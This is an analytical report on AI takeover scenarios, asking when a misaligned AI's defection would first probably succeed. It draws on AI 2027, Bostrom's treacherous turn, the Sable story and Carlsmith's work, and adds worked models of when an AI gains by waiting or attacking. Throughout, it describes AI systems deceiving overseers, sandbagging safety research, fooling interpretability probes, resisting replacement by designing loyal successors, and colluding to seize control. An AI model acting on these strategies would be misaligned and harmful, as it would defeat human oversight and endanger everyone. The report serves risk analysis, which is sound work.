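# Where AI transition scenarios place the moment when AI resistance could first succeed

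## The published scenarios and the question put to them

An AI transition scenario is a story about how the world might get from today's AI systems to systems that outperform people at almost everything. Researchers who study AI risk have published a good number of these scenarios, and in many of them people lose control, though how they lose it varies greatly. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), an AI system releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a decline that nobody could date. AI systems become ever better at hitting targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, while human reasoning steers events less and less. Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point"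 at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

An AI system that can wait may be able to win long before it attacks, so a scenario that dates the attack is harder to study than it looks. Anyone hoping to prevent the attack needs the earlier date, which this report calls the decisive moment. It is the first time at which defection (an AI system acting against the people responsible for controlling it, openly or in secret) would probably succeed and nobody could reverse it. In *AI 2027*, the decisive moment may come years before the attack. In Christiano's first story, no AI system ever launches an attack, and it is unclear whether there is a decisive moment.

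### Scenarios, forecasts and models

A forecast gives a probability for a claim that will later prove true or false. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published one in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. By this they roughly mean an AI system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

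A formal model states its assumptions as equations, so a critic can change one disputed input, keep the rest, and see how the answer changes. The same group maintains such a model, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain their favorite way of anchoring it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend the trend to the level they associate with fully automated coding. To use invented numbers, if uplift is 1.5 today and the target is 5, then (uplift − 1) has to grow from 0.5 to 4. That takes three doublings, or eighteen months at six months per doubling.

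A scenario is harder to write, because its authors must say what happens next even where nobody can know. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The plot needs its AI systems to have particular goals, so the team picked some, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of maybe 10% or 20%. Always choosing the most likely next step can also produce an unlikely story. In Lifland's hypothetical, every month carries a 3% chance of something wild, so a writer who follows the most likely course will leave every month calm. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one wild event over five years is about 84%. Christiano similarly concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe, including his own, is bound to be highly unlikely.

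Mid-2030 is therefore a date in the story, and nobody on the team has offered it as a forecast. When the group revised its forecasts, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the new version put superintelligence at 2034 and contained no guess about when AI might destroy humanity. The team has changed its forecasts repeatedly without changing the story. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which Kokotajlo gave even odds of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board: 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later, and the end of 2029 by that August. In its November 2026 update, the team returned to 2027, though for a somewhat different milestone. One reason was an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator,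 which implied that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The published story was never the team's middle guess. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the final text, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as something like an 80th-percentile fast case.

Some scenarios are not meant as predictions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its set from nine yes-or-no questions about AI, such as whether any developer has a clear lead and whether a method exists for aligning systems too capable for people to supervise. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG staff discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten types. The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Rodriguez and Cox's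 (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, he presents it as a proposal for what governments should do.

The calendar dates in a scenario help little in finding the decisive moment. The order of events helps more, because the authors usually have an argument for it. If an AI system in a story holds back until it controls factories, that is a claim about what it would need to win, and the claim's truth doesn't depend on whether the year is 2028 or 2040.

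### Misalignment, takeover and takeoff

An AI system is misaligned when it has goals or dispositions that differ from those its developers intended. In *AI 2027*, for example, the developers want an honest system, but their training process can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, and elsewhere it rewards claims that merely look honest. The resulting system is like a chief executive who follows regulations only as far as he must. A misaligned system need not plot against anyone. An earlier system in the same story slightly distorts the truth to please its overseers but otherwise does its work.

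In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people would reject gain control of the most important decisions, and people cannot take that control back. This can happen without bloodshed. Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order that their automated forces ignore. If every means of enforcing the order depends on the same systems, the takeover is already complete.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, takeoff is fast. The first AI system that can replace the best human coder in AI research arrives in March 2027, and one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives nine months later, in December. *AI 2027* treats a pace up to about five times slower or faster as plausible, so the year's progress could take anywhere from under three months to five years. A slow takeoff might last a decade or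 more, giving laws and institutions time to respond to each generation of systems. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern when any of this begins, and it seems to shape the plot more. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, is set in 2027, but Veld expects that much of it would play out similarly in 2030 or 2035. His scenario does rely on a fast takeoff. Christiano's stories rely on a slower one, because they need AI to spread widely through the economy first, though he writes that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect the same basic problems to arise inside a single AI lab.

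In a unipolar world, a single AI system or project dominates, while in a multipolar world several share power. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads its domestic competitors by three to nine months, which is close to unipolar when AI is compressing years of research into weeks. Veld cuts the lead to one month and gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, so his world is multipolar. The difference affects when resistance could succeed, because an AI system surrounded by near-equals has to beat them as well as its human overseers.

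### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The best-known argument that an AI system might hold back until it could win comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In his scenario, automation works well for years, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgment. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer, and all their data support this. Meanwhile, a research group tests a much more general system in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. The system behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to remake the world to suit its own values.

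The AI's goals don't have to change for this to happen. While it is weak, resistance would fail and its developers would shut it down or retrain it, so cooperating is the best policy for almost any goal it might have. Once it is strong enough for resistance to succeed, cooperating gains it nothing it could not take, and the same reasoning that led it to behave well for years leads it to attack.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and two of his variations make it harder to guard against. In one, the AI does not try to survive. It expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals, so it may malfunction in a way that leads them to trust the next system more. In the other, the AI starts without deceit, so there is at first no hidden plan to find. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and it begins by giving useful answers and earning money because those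 are the only methods it knows. Later it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It goes ahead if it is already strong enough, and otherwise may keep the idea to itself until it is.

The argument depends on the AI judging its own chances well. A system that overestimates its chances would act too early and give people a warning shot, a harmful but recoverable incident that reveals the danger in time. A system that expects its developers to replace it next month may not be able to wait.

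This limits what people can learn from watching an AI system behave well. Testing a system repeatedly in realistic conditions before release helps establish that it is safe only if an unsafe system would produce different results. If both would pass, no number of passes changes the odds that the system is safe. A system that cooperates because it would lose a fight will pass for as long as it would lose, so its record doesn't show how it would act after the decisive moment. Failures are still informative, but people can count on using what they learn from them only before that moment.

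John Danaher, a legal scholar, raises a problem for this line of thought in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists are philosophers of religion who deny that apparently pointless suffering counts against the existence of God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom argues in the same way, since he too holds that when a mind is far superior to ours, we can't make an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. If good behavior can never count in an AI system's favor, it is hard to say what would, and Danaher finds no clear answer in Bostrom's book. He accepts much of Bostrom's case and leaves open whether the comparison reduces the position to absurdity or gives one more reason to worry about building such systems.

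Danaher's objection is strong against the sweeping version of the claim, but it does not refute the narrower claim that behavioral tests become less informative as a system becomes able to recognize them and foresee the consequences of failing. A system that can do neither cannot deliberately fake its results, and evidence from a system's internal workings does not depend in the same way on how the system chooses to behave. How much the treacherous turn undermines safety testing therefore depends on whether systems can fool the tests before they can successfully resist human control.

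### From the sharpest moment to the faintest

At one extreme, Bostrom's book describes a single system whose behavior changes at one pivot point. *AI 2027* develops a similar idea month by month for one line of AI systems, each helping to build the next. Veld's scenario starts from the same premises but narrows the gap between competitors and assumes that an AI system facing shutdown would resist.

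Christiano's essay contains two stories, which belong at different places on the scale. The first is the slow loss of control, which has no date. The second is about influence-seeking systems, which act to gain and keep power, including by appearing helpful, and it ends in a sudden breakdown at a time nobody can predict. Christiano has since become much more specific about timing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he said in a November 2026 interview that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

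In other scenarios, no AI needs to defect. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch traces the danger to "robust agent-agnostic processes", social processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out their steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state because those systems stop needing human participation.

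Two other works give reasons to doubt that a decisive moment has to come. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, with no single agent in a position to turn against people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, while people keep control of it.

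## What counts as a decisive defection moment

Stories about losing control of AI often treat four different dates as one. The decisive moment is when defection would first probably succeed permanently. The point of no return is the last time people could still have kept or regained control. The open attack is the first defection that people cannot mistake for anything else. Recognition is when people understand how much control they have lost. It may come before an attack, if someone uncovers a plot, or well after one, if the victims still expect to win.

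The word "defection" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where it has a narrower meaning. There, a system defects when it drops the developers' goal and turns to a goal of its own that it picked up in training. Until then, it performs well on the developers' goal only because doing so serves its own. Such a defection can do great damage without being decisive. According to the paper, if the system runs large-scale infrastructure, the results could be catastrophic, though people would probably still recover.

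An invented case shows how far apart the four dates can be. An island state hands its power grid, port and payment system to a single AI system, finishing with payments in March. If the AI refused orders from then on, it would probably win, because rebuilding the manual controls takes six weeks and the island has only two weeks of food. That makes March the decisive moment. But the AI keeps obeying, and the island's engineers could still rebuild the manual controls if the AI didn't notice. The point of no return comes in September, when the last engineer who knows how to rebuild them dies. In November the AI locks the ministers out. They see at once that it has turned on them, but they expect to have the port back by Christmas and don't realize until January that they won't get it back.

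Now suppose that the island had scrapped its manual controls and dismissed its engineers in January, and that the old payment system will stop working in March whatever anyone does. The point of no return comes two months before the decisive moment. Recognition could also come before the decisive moment, if an auditor works this out in February, but it would be too late to help. If the ministers then do whatever the AI asks, the AI never openly attacks.

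Or the AI may overestimate its strength and attack in February, when it controls only the grid and the port. The islanders can still pay fishing boats to bring in food, so they hold out for six weeks, restore the manual controls and disconnect the AI. The attack and recognition happen on the same day, and the decisive moment and the point of no return never occur.

An AI that attacks too early could still do catastrophic harm. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses the term "Major Strategic Advantage" for a level of strength that lets an AI put human society at catastrophic risk. His example of acting too early is a plan that kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. He also points out that a defecting AI may seek only more freedom to act, or a way to stop stronger AI systems from taking over, so the first defection could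 come at a level of strength well below what a takeover requires.

The point of no return is the deadline for preventing a takeover. In *The date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*, Kokotajlo defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own versions. Those systems might need years to conquer the world, but he thinks it is already too late to stop them. In another, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and it has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the danger seriously. No AI system in that example could yet win a fight, so the point of no return comes well before any decisive moment. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose their influence gradually over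 several years, and that the loss may already have begun. His standard is looser than the definition above, since people could lose most of their influence and still have some chance of keeping control.

Deciding when a defection has become irreversible also takes some care. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) gives an example from spaceflight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, including a fix for this error. With AI, the means of correction include off switches, retraining, backup systems and staff who can do the work by hand. A defection becomes irreversible once it disables enough of them.

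The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains a stricter test, self-sufficient AI, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Self-sufficient AI systems operate the mines, factories, power plants and robots they depend on. If every human died of a plague, these systems could keep running and multiplying. AI systems might take over before then, but they would have to keep people alive and working for them, and those people might get a chance to regain control.

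### One system, several systems, or no plan at all

Yudkowsky and others use "first critical try" to mean the first time that an alignment failure would be fatal. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks who would have to defect for the failure to be fatal. He ties the phrase to a "decisive strategic advantage", which means roughly that AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until AI has that advantage, people can be safe because AI systems are unable to take over, but afterwards they are safe only if AI systems choose not to. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when this change happens.

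Researchers can still learn from weaker systems, as both Carlsmith and Yudkowsky accept. But Yudkowsky worries that the lessons may fail when the stakes are higher, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

In the simplest case, one AI system could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith calls this a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should try to prevent it, and may be able to do so indefinitely, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system.

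Preventing it may create a different problem. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant whose work no human understands may take another AI that does understand it. Suppose that only agents B, C and D can keep agent A in check. Then the four together may be able to overpower everyone else, which Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage. He notes that they have this advantage only if they can coordinate, and they may lack a channel that people can't monitor. Cutting off such channels might therefore work against systems that are only somewhat better than people, but he expects it to be difficult against far more capable ones.

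AI systems could also disempower people without working together. In Carlsmith's example, agent A escapes from a lab and copies itself onto servers in one country. Some time later, agent B does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that A exists. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, they eventually lose control, even if the AI systems are fighting each other. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with A before B gets going, but if they are a few days apart, they may not have. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes correlation over a short period from correlation over a long one, and considers the short-period kind harder to avoid. It is also harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting off communication doesn't stop it.

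Carlsmith gives two reasons why systems with no common plan might all defect in the same week. A war or a natural disaster could improve the odds for many systems at once. Or one system's visible rebellion could set off the others, either because it causes disorder they can exploit or because they expect to be worse off if people catch and correct the first system.

Uncoordinated defections should count only if they could plausibly happen close enough together to overwhelm the response. Without this limit, the decisive moment would arrive too easily. If every AI system in a country turned on its users in the same second, the country might never recover, and that could become true quite early. But without coordination, such an event is so improbable that we learn little from considering it.

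It is also unclear what counts as one system. In 2024, Carlsmith treated AI instances as a single agent if they shared a causal history and worked toward the same outcomes in the world. Copies of a model would count as one agent, as would a successor that the model had trained to have its goals, but systems from different labs would not, even if their goals happened to be similar. Later, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith suggested a simpler rule that counts each running copy as a separate AI. If ten thousand copies of a model could take over together, they have a unilateral advantage under the old rule and a coordination advantage under the new one. The new rule usefully draws attention to whether the copies can communicate and whether they want the same thing, which they may not if each wants power for itself.

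### When waiting pays

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that "able to take over" is a simplification. Any attempt has some probability of success, so AI may gain the advantage through a succession of systems with better and better odds, with no single decisive point. His later essay uses a broader idea, the global vulnerability condition. People are in this condition when they keep control only because AI systems choose not to seize it or because active restrictions hold, and there is a real chance they would lose control permanently if these failed. This can be true long before an attack would probably succeed. He also distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from power-seeking that might well fail. An AI with a 30% chance of success has to weigh the consequences of failure, which an AI with an easy win can ignore.

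In a simple model of what an AI might do while its odds are improving, one misaligned AI system can attack once, in any of four periods. Its chance of success rises as it gains access and ability, from 10% to 30%, 60% and finally 90%. Between periods, its developers may replace it with a system that has different goals. Winning is worth 1 to it, and failing or being replaced is worth 0. If "probably" means more likely than not, the decisive moment is period three.

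Working backward from the last period gives the AI's best plan. In period four it has nothing left to wait for, so it attacks, and its position is worth 0.90, its chance of success. In period three, attacking has a 0.60 chance of success. Waiting carries a 10% chance of replacement, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the AI waits. By the same comparison, its position in any earlier period is worth the larger of p and (1 − r) × V, where p is the chance of success now, r is the chance of replacement and V is what its position will be worth next period.

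| Period | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, 10% replacement risk | Value of waiting, 60% replacement risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

At the 10% risk, waiting is better in each of the first three periods, so the AI behaves well until period four. This is a numerical example of Bostrom's treacherous turn. The decisive moment passes in period three without an attack. As of period one, the AI has a 66% chance of taking over, and its behavior gives people no sign of trouble until it attacks.

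At the 60% risk, the AI would attack in period three if it got that far, since attacking gives it a 0.60 chance of winning and waiting gives it 0.36. It would also attack in period two, where attacking gives it 0.30 and waiting gives it 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24. In period one, waiting is slightly better. The AI therefore attacks in period two, before the decisive moment, and 70% of such attempts fail visibly. Counting from period one, there is a 60% chance that the developers replace the AI before it acts, a 28% chance that it attacks and fails, and a 12% chance that it wins.

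Between those two risks, the plan changes in steps. The AI waits until period four to attack if the replacement risk is below one third, until period three if it is between one third and one half, and until period two if it is between one half and two thirds. Above two thirds, it attacks immediately. These thresholds depend on the factor by which its chance of success grows each period. That chance triples from period one to period two, then doubles, then grows by only half, so with each period a smaller risk of replacement is enough to make the AI stop waiting.

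All of this depends on the odds improving. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) analyzes a case in which they don't. The AI always succeeds if it attacks, faces the same risk of shutdown in every period, and earns a steady reward while it runs. In his numerical example, the shutdown risk is 1% per period and the AI values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. Obeying is then worth about 50 periods of reward. Attacking is worth 99, minus any losses from the attack, so the AI attacks if those losses are below about 49. Since nothing changes from one period to the next, it attacks at once or never. Such a model can show whether an AI would attack, but it rules out an AI that hides for years or a failed attempt that warns people.

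### Buying off an attack

In the period-two example with the 60% replacement risk, the developers could offer the AI something it values at 0.35 in return for permanently giving up attacking. If the deal binds both sides, the AI accepts, because 0.35 is more than the value of either attacking or waiting. With the 10% risk, it would refuse the same offer, because waiting would then be worth 0.73. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the general argument that an AI able to try to seize power, but unsure of success, might cooperate if given the option.

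The AI also has to believe the offer. If it thinks there is an even chance that the developers will break their word, a promise of 0.35 is worth only 0.175 to it, and it attacks. The offer prevents the attack only if the AI is at least 86% confident that the developers will keep their word. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, identifies credibility as the central obstacle to such deals. Developers can offer more to make up for doubt, but an implausibly generous offer is also hard to believe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mostly agrees that credibility is a bottleneck but argues that it is easier to fix than earlier work assumed.

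People might not have to hand over a third of the world to offer an AI something it values at 0.35. Redwood Research points out that an AI may care much more about getting something than about getting everything, in which case a small share of resources could be worth 0.35 to it. The proposal is also aimed at weaker systems, which have at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future and, in this model, would accept very little.

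The result also depends on the model's assumption that being replaced and failing are each worth zero to the AI. Redwood Research notes that a successor might share the AI's goals. If the AI expected that, it would lose nothing by being replaced, and it could wait until period four to attack however often the developers retrained. Failure may also be worse than zero. Carlsmith lists aversion to failure among the things an AI would weigh, along with how much it wants power, how much it dislikes what it must do to get it, and how content it would be to keep cooperating.

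Suppose a failed attack carries a penalty of 0.5 for the AI, and the replacement risk is still 60%. The AI no longer attacks in period two, because its expected gain, 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.5, is negative. It waits until period three and attacks then, with a 60% chance of success. In this example, the penalty slightly reduces the AI's overall chance of winning, from 12% to just under 10%, but greatly reduces the chance that people get a warning by witnessing a failed attempt, from 28% to about 6%.

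### Four questions for every scenario

If one AI system could win alone, a scenario has to explain only why that system is misaligned. If several are needed, it has to explain why all of them are misaligned, and how they coordinate or why they defect at nearly the same time. This is easier to believe of copies of one model, which probably share the same flaws, than of systems from companies that train their models differently.

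The faster an AI's chance of success rises, the more precisely the decisive moment can be dated. If the chance jumps from 5% to 95% in a month, taking "probably" to mean 90% rather than 50% moves the date by less than a month. If it rises by one percentage point a month, the same choice moves the date by more than three years. A slow rise also leaves a long period in which an AI under pressure might resist despite poor odds.

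Scenarios differ in whether an AI chooses the moment of defection. In the four-period model, the AI decides when to defect, so developers can influence the timing by changing the replacement risk or offering a deal. When uncoordinated systems fail together after a war or a disaster, the shock may determine the timing. No single system can then call off the defection, and a deal with one may leave the others free to defect.

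*What is visible beforehand?* Only evidence that arrives before the point of no return can help people keep control. Failed attacks are the most obvious evidence, but a patient AI doesn't make any. People can often observe what an AI could do more easily than what it intends. In March, the AI's behavior gave no sign that it would turn on the people on the island in November, but they could have seen that their food would last two weeks and that repairs would take six.

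## A single AI lineage that waits until it can win

Bostrom's treacherous turn needs only one AI system, as long as it is patient. Two longer stories show how that patience might look to the people around the system. In the Sable story, one system outwits the company that built it. In *AI 2027*, each AI system helps design the next, so later systems can continue a plan that an earlier one began.

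### Sable

The story of an AI named Sable fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story opens in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a reasoning model, and sets it to work on a large collection of math problems. Sable reasons in lists of numbers instead of English, so nobody can follow its reasoning, and while it works on the problems it also begins to plan how to get around its developers. Later it secretly copies itself to computers that Galvanic doesn't control. It isn't yet superintelligent and still depends on people to keep the power on. Eventually it causes a pandemic that comes in several waves.

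The book doesn't say when Sable's victory becomes assured, and a story in which the AI wins can't show how likely it was to win. Sable's escape is the best candidate for the decisive moment. Until then, Galvanic could have ended the plan without knowing about it, by switching Sable off or replacing it for ordinary commercial reasons. After the escape, nothing Galvanic does to its own copies is enough to stop the plan. People might still have won if they had known they were in a fight, because the escaped copies need chips, electricity and money, and governments can cut off all three. That would put the point of no return somewhat later. Even the pandemic isn't an open attack in the sense used here, since its victims don't know that an AI is behind it.

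Galvanic's staff could see Sable's answers and how much computing power it used, but not its plans. They knew they were running a powerful system whose reasoning they couldn't read. Sable reasoned in number vectors, and if it had reasoned in English, its plan might have been in Galvanic's logs. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version of the story, lists reasoning in number vectors among the abilities that Sable has and the strongest existing models lack, though it describes them as plausible within a few years.

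A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. This matters in a story about a surprise, because if weaker systems had already tried to escape and failed, Galvanic would have known what to look for. *AI 2027* also covers the weaker systems, and it dates most of the steps to the month.

### The case against Agent-4

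In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and to gain influence, and it knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's. It does most of its work well, because OpenBrain would notice a drop in quality and correct it through training. But it holds back on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it, and on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or actually solve alignment.

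Unlike Sable, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. If it keeps OpenBrain's trust, it will get to design the next system, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that someone would probably notice an escape eventually, so the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits for Agent-4.

The safety team catches it anyway. In one test, the older Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, which should make them slightly worse at everything, but they get better at some alignment tasks. The suspected reason is that doing a job badly on purpose without making it obvious takes careful thought, which the noise disrupts. The team's probes, which are detectors trained to recognize certain kinds of thinking from a system's internal activity, also keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when Agent-4 is working on something unrelated. The team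 has also built deliberately misaligned models to practice on, and its tests and training methods don't reliably expose or fix the misalignment.

None of this proves that Agent-4 is plotting. Probes give false alarms, and an AI that does alignment research has to think about deception as part of its job. The practice models show only that a plot could survive training. AI systems also often respond to small changes, such as noise, in ways that nobody can explain.

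Two results that a skeptic could explain away individually can together make a plot more likely than not. Suppose the staff initially think there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is plotting. They think there is a 90% chance that the probes would fire this often if it were, and a 50% chance if it weren't. The alarms then raise the chance of a plot only to 31%. If the noise result is also four times as likely from a plotting system as from an innocent one, and the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance rises to 64%.

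In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A member who thought a plot was 64% likely could still have voted with the majority if she was certain that a pause would hand the lead to China and considered that almost as bad as an AI takeover.

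OpenBrain then retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is still plotting, but more carefully, and the safety team has less evidence than it had before the vote.

There might be even less evidence than this. *AI 2027* says it is very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 at all, partly because it is uncertain how hard the leading company would look.

### Two and a half years of good behavior

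Agent-4 has its own alignment problem, since it starts out knowing little more than people do about how to give an AI chosen goals. But its 300,000 copies work at sixty times human speed, and would do about 1.5 million years' worth of research every month if a shortage of computing power for experiments didn't slow them down. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project, and many Agent-3 copies whose judgment they can't rely on. Agent-4 can also do most of the work openly, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making it loyal to OpenBrain.

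OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company in November. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring but is far too weak to follow what Agent-5 is doing. People can still read all the code but can't understand it. Agent-5 also builds a tool for inspecting an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless.

In *AI 2027*, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly by December, and most of those with access spend hours a day with it. It could plausibly attempt a coup at this point, but people could probably still "pull the plug". So it keeps giving good advice, trades a few favors, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

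The decisive moment comes once Agent-5's covert campaign would probably succeed, which is December 2027 at the latest. In the story, people would probably defeat a coup that month, but it is also probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Both can be true because Agent-5 doesn't need a coup to defect, since the definition of defection includes covert action. If it attacked openly, its overseers would try to shut it down. As long as it is helpful and controls the evidence they see, they have no reason to, and meanwhile it takes over the systems they would need for a fight. An open coup becomes very likely to succeed later, at an unspecified time in 2028 or 2029.

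| | Date in the race ending | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive moment | December 2027 at the latest | Agent-5's quiet campaign would probably succeed |
| Point of no return | End of December 2027 | People have lost their last plausible chance to keep control |
| Recognition | Late 2029 | People know that AI would overpower them if it turned on them |
| Open attack | Mid-2030 | AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

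About two and a half years pass between the point of no return and the attack, and for most people they are good years. In 2028, Agent-5 becomes available to the public, manages the economy well and directs the building of new factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. It persuades the American military to give it a larger role by warning that China is building terrifying weapons with AI, while the Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. By late 2029, most diseases have cures and the government pays everyone a luxurious basic income. People know they would lose a fight against the AI, but they wrongly think it is on their side.

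Progress on alignment outside OpenBrain would come too late to help. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that individuals need their own AI, running locally and loyal to them. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. He allowed that academics or small companies might work out in 2028 how to align a human-level system, but Agent-5 would already be too far ahead and might sabotage them. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn by then to evaluate an AI's alignment. With a good enough test, they might at least have learned that Agent-5 wasn't loyal.

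Agent-5 hopes to use the resources of space in the long run, and it would lose only a tiny fraction of them by waiting a few years. It could lose everything if it attacked and failed, since people still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical strength. Suppose waiting reduces what it could win by a fraction c and raises its chance of success from p to q. Waiting is better whenever q × (1 − c) is greater than p. If c is one in a million, Agent-5 should wait even if waiting improves its chance only from 99% to 99.001%.

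In the four-period model from the previous section, an AI had a reason to hurry because its developers might replace it with a system that had different goals. Agent-5 faces little risk from replacement because it helps choose its successor. In 2028 it reaches an understanding with DeepCent-2, a misaligned Chinese system that has worked out what Agent-5 is doing. The next year, the two systems propose a treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. International monitors correctly verify that America switches all its chips to Consensus-1, but the new AI serves the two systems that designed it.

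Each model therefore passes the plan on by building it into its successor. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Consensus-1 inherits that goal as part of the deal. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens all the time in ordinary research. Only the collective tries to preserve itself. Agent-4 and Agent-5 are one agent under Carlsmith's earlier rule, which counted a successor trained to share a model's goals as the same agent. Replacing a suspicious model with a newer one would normally protect people, but not if the suspicious model designs the new one.

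### Why people trust it more each week

By 2029, every week without a betrayal makes people in the story more confident that there won't be one. AI safety researchers have predicted one disaster after another, and none has happened. Some admit they were wrong. The others have no new arguments, and their old ones now sound like conspiracy theories.

Some of the public's growing trust is reasonable. Suppose people start with a 50% chance that the AI is loyal, a 25% chance that it is disloyal and impatient, and a 25% chance that it is disloyal and patient. An impatient AI has a 10% chance of revealing itself each week, while a patient one never does. After a quiet year, people can almost rule out an impatient AI, and the chance that theirs is loyal rises to about 67%. It can't go higher, because a loyal AI and a patient one behave identically. The chance that the AI is disloyal and patient also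 rises, from 25% to 33%.

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits unusually long by human standards because it can still improve its odds by gaining more power. People mistakenly find the hundredth week without trouble as reassuring as the first. In early 2030, Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until people are in the way. Then it releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray.

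### The same evidence with a different vote

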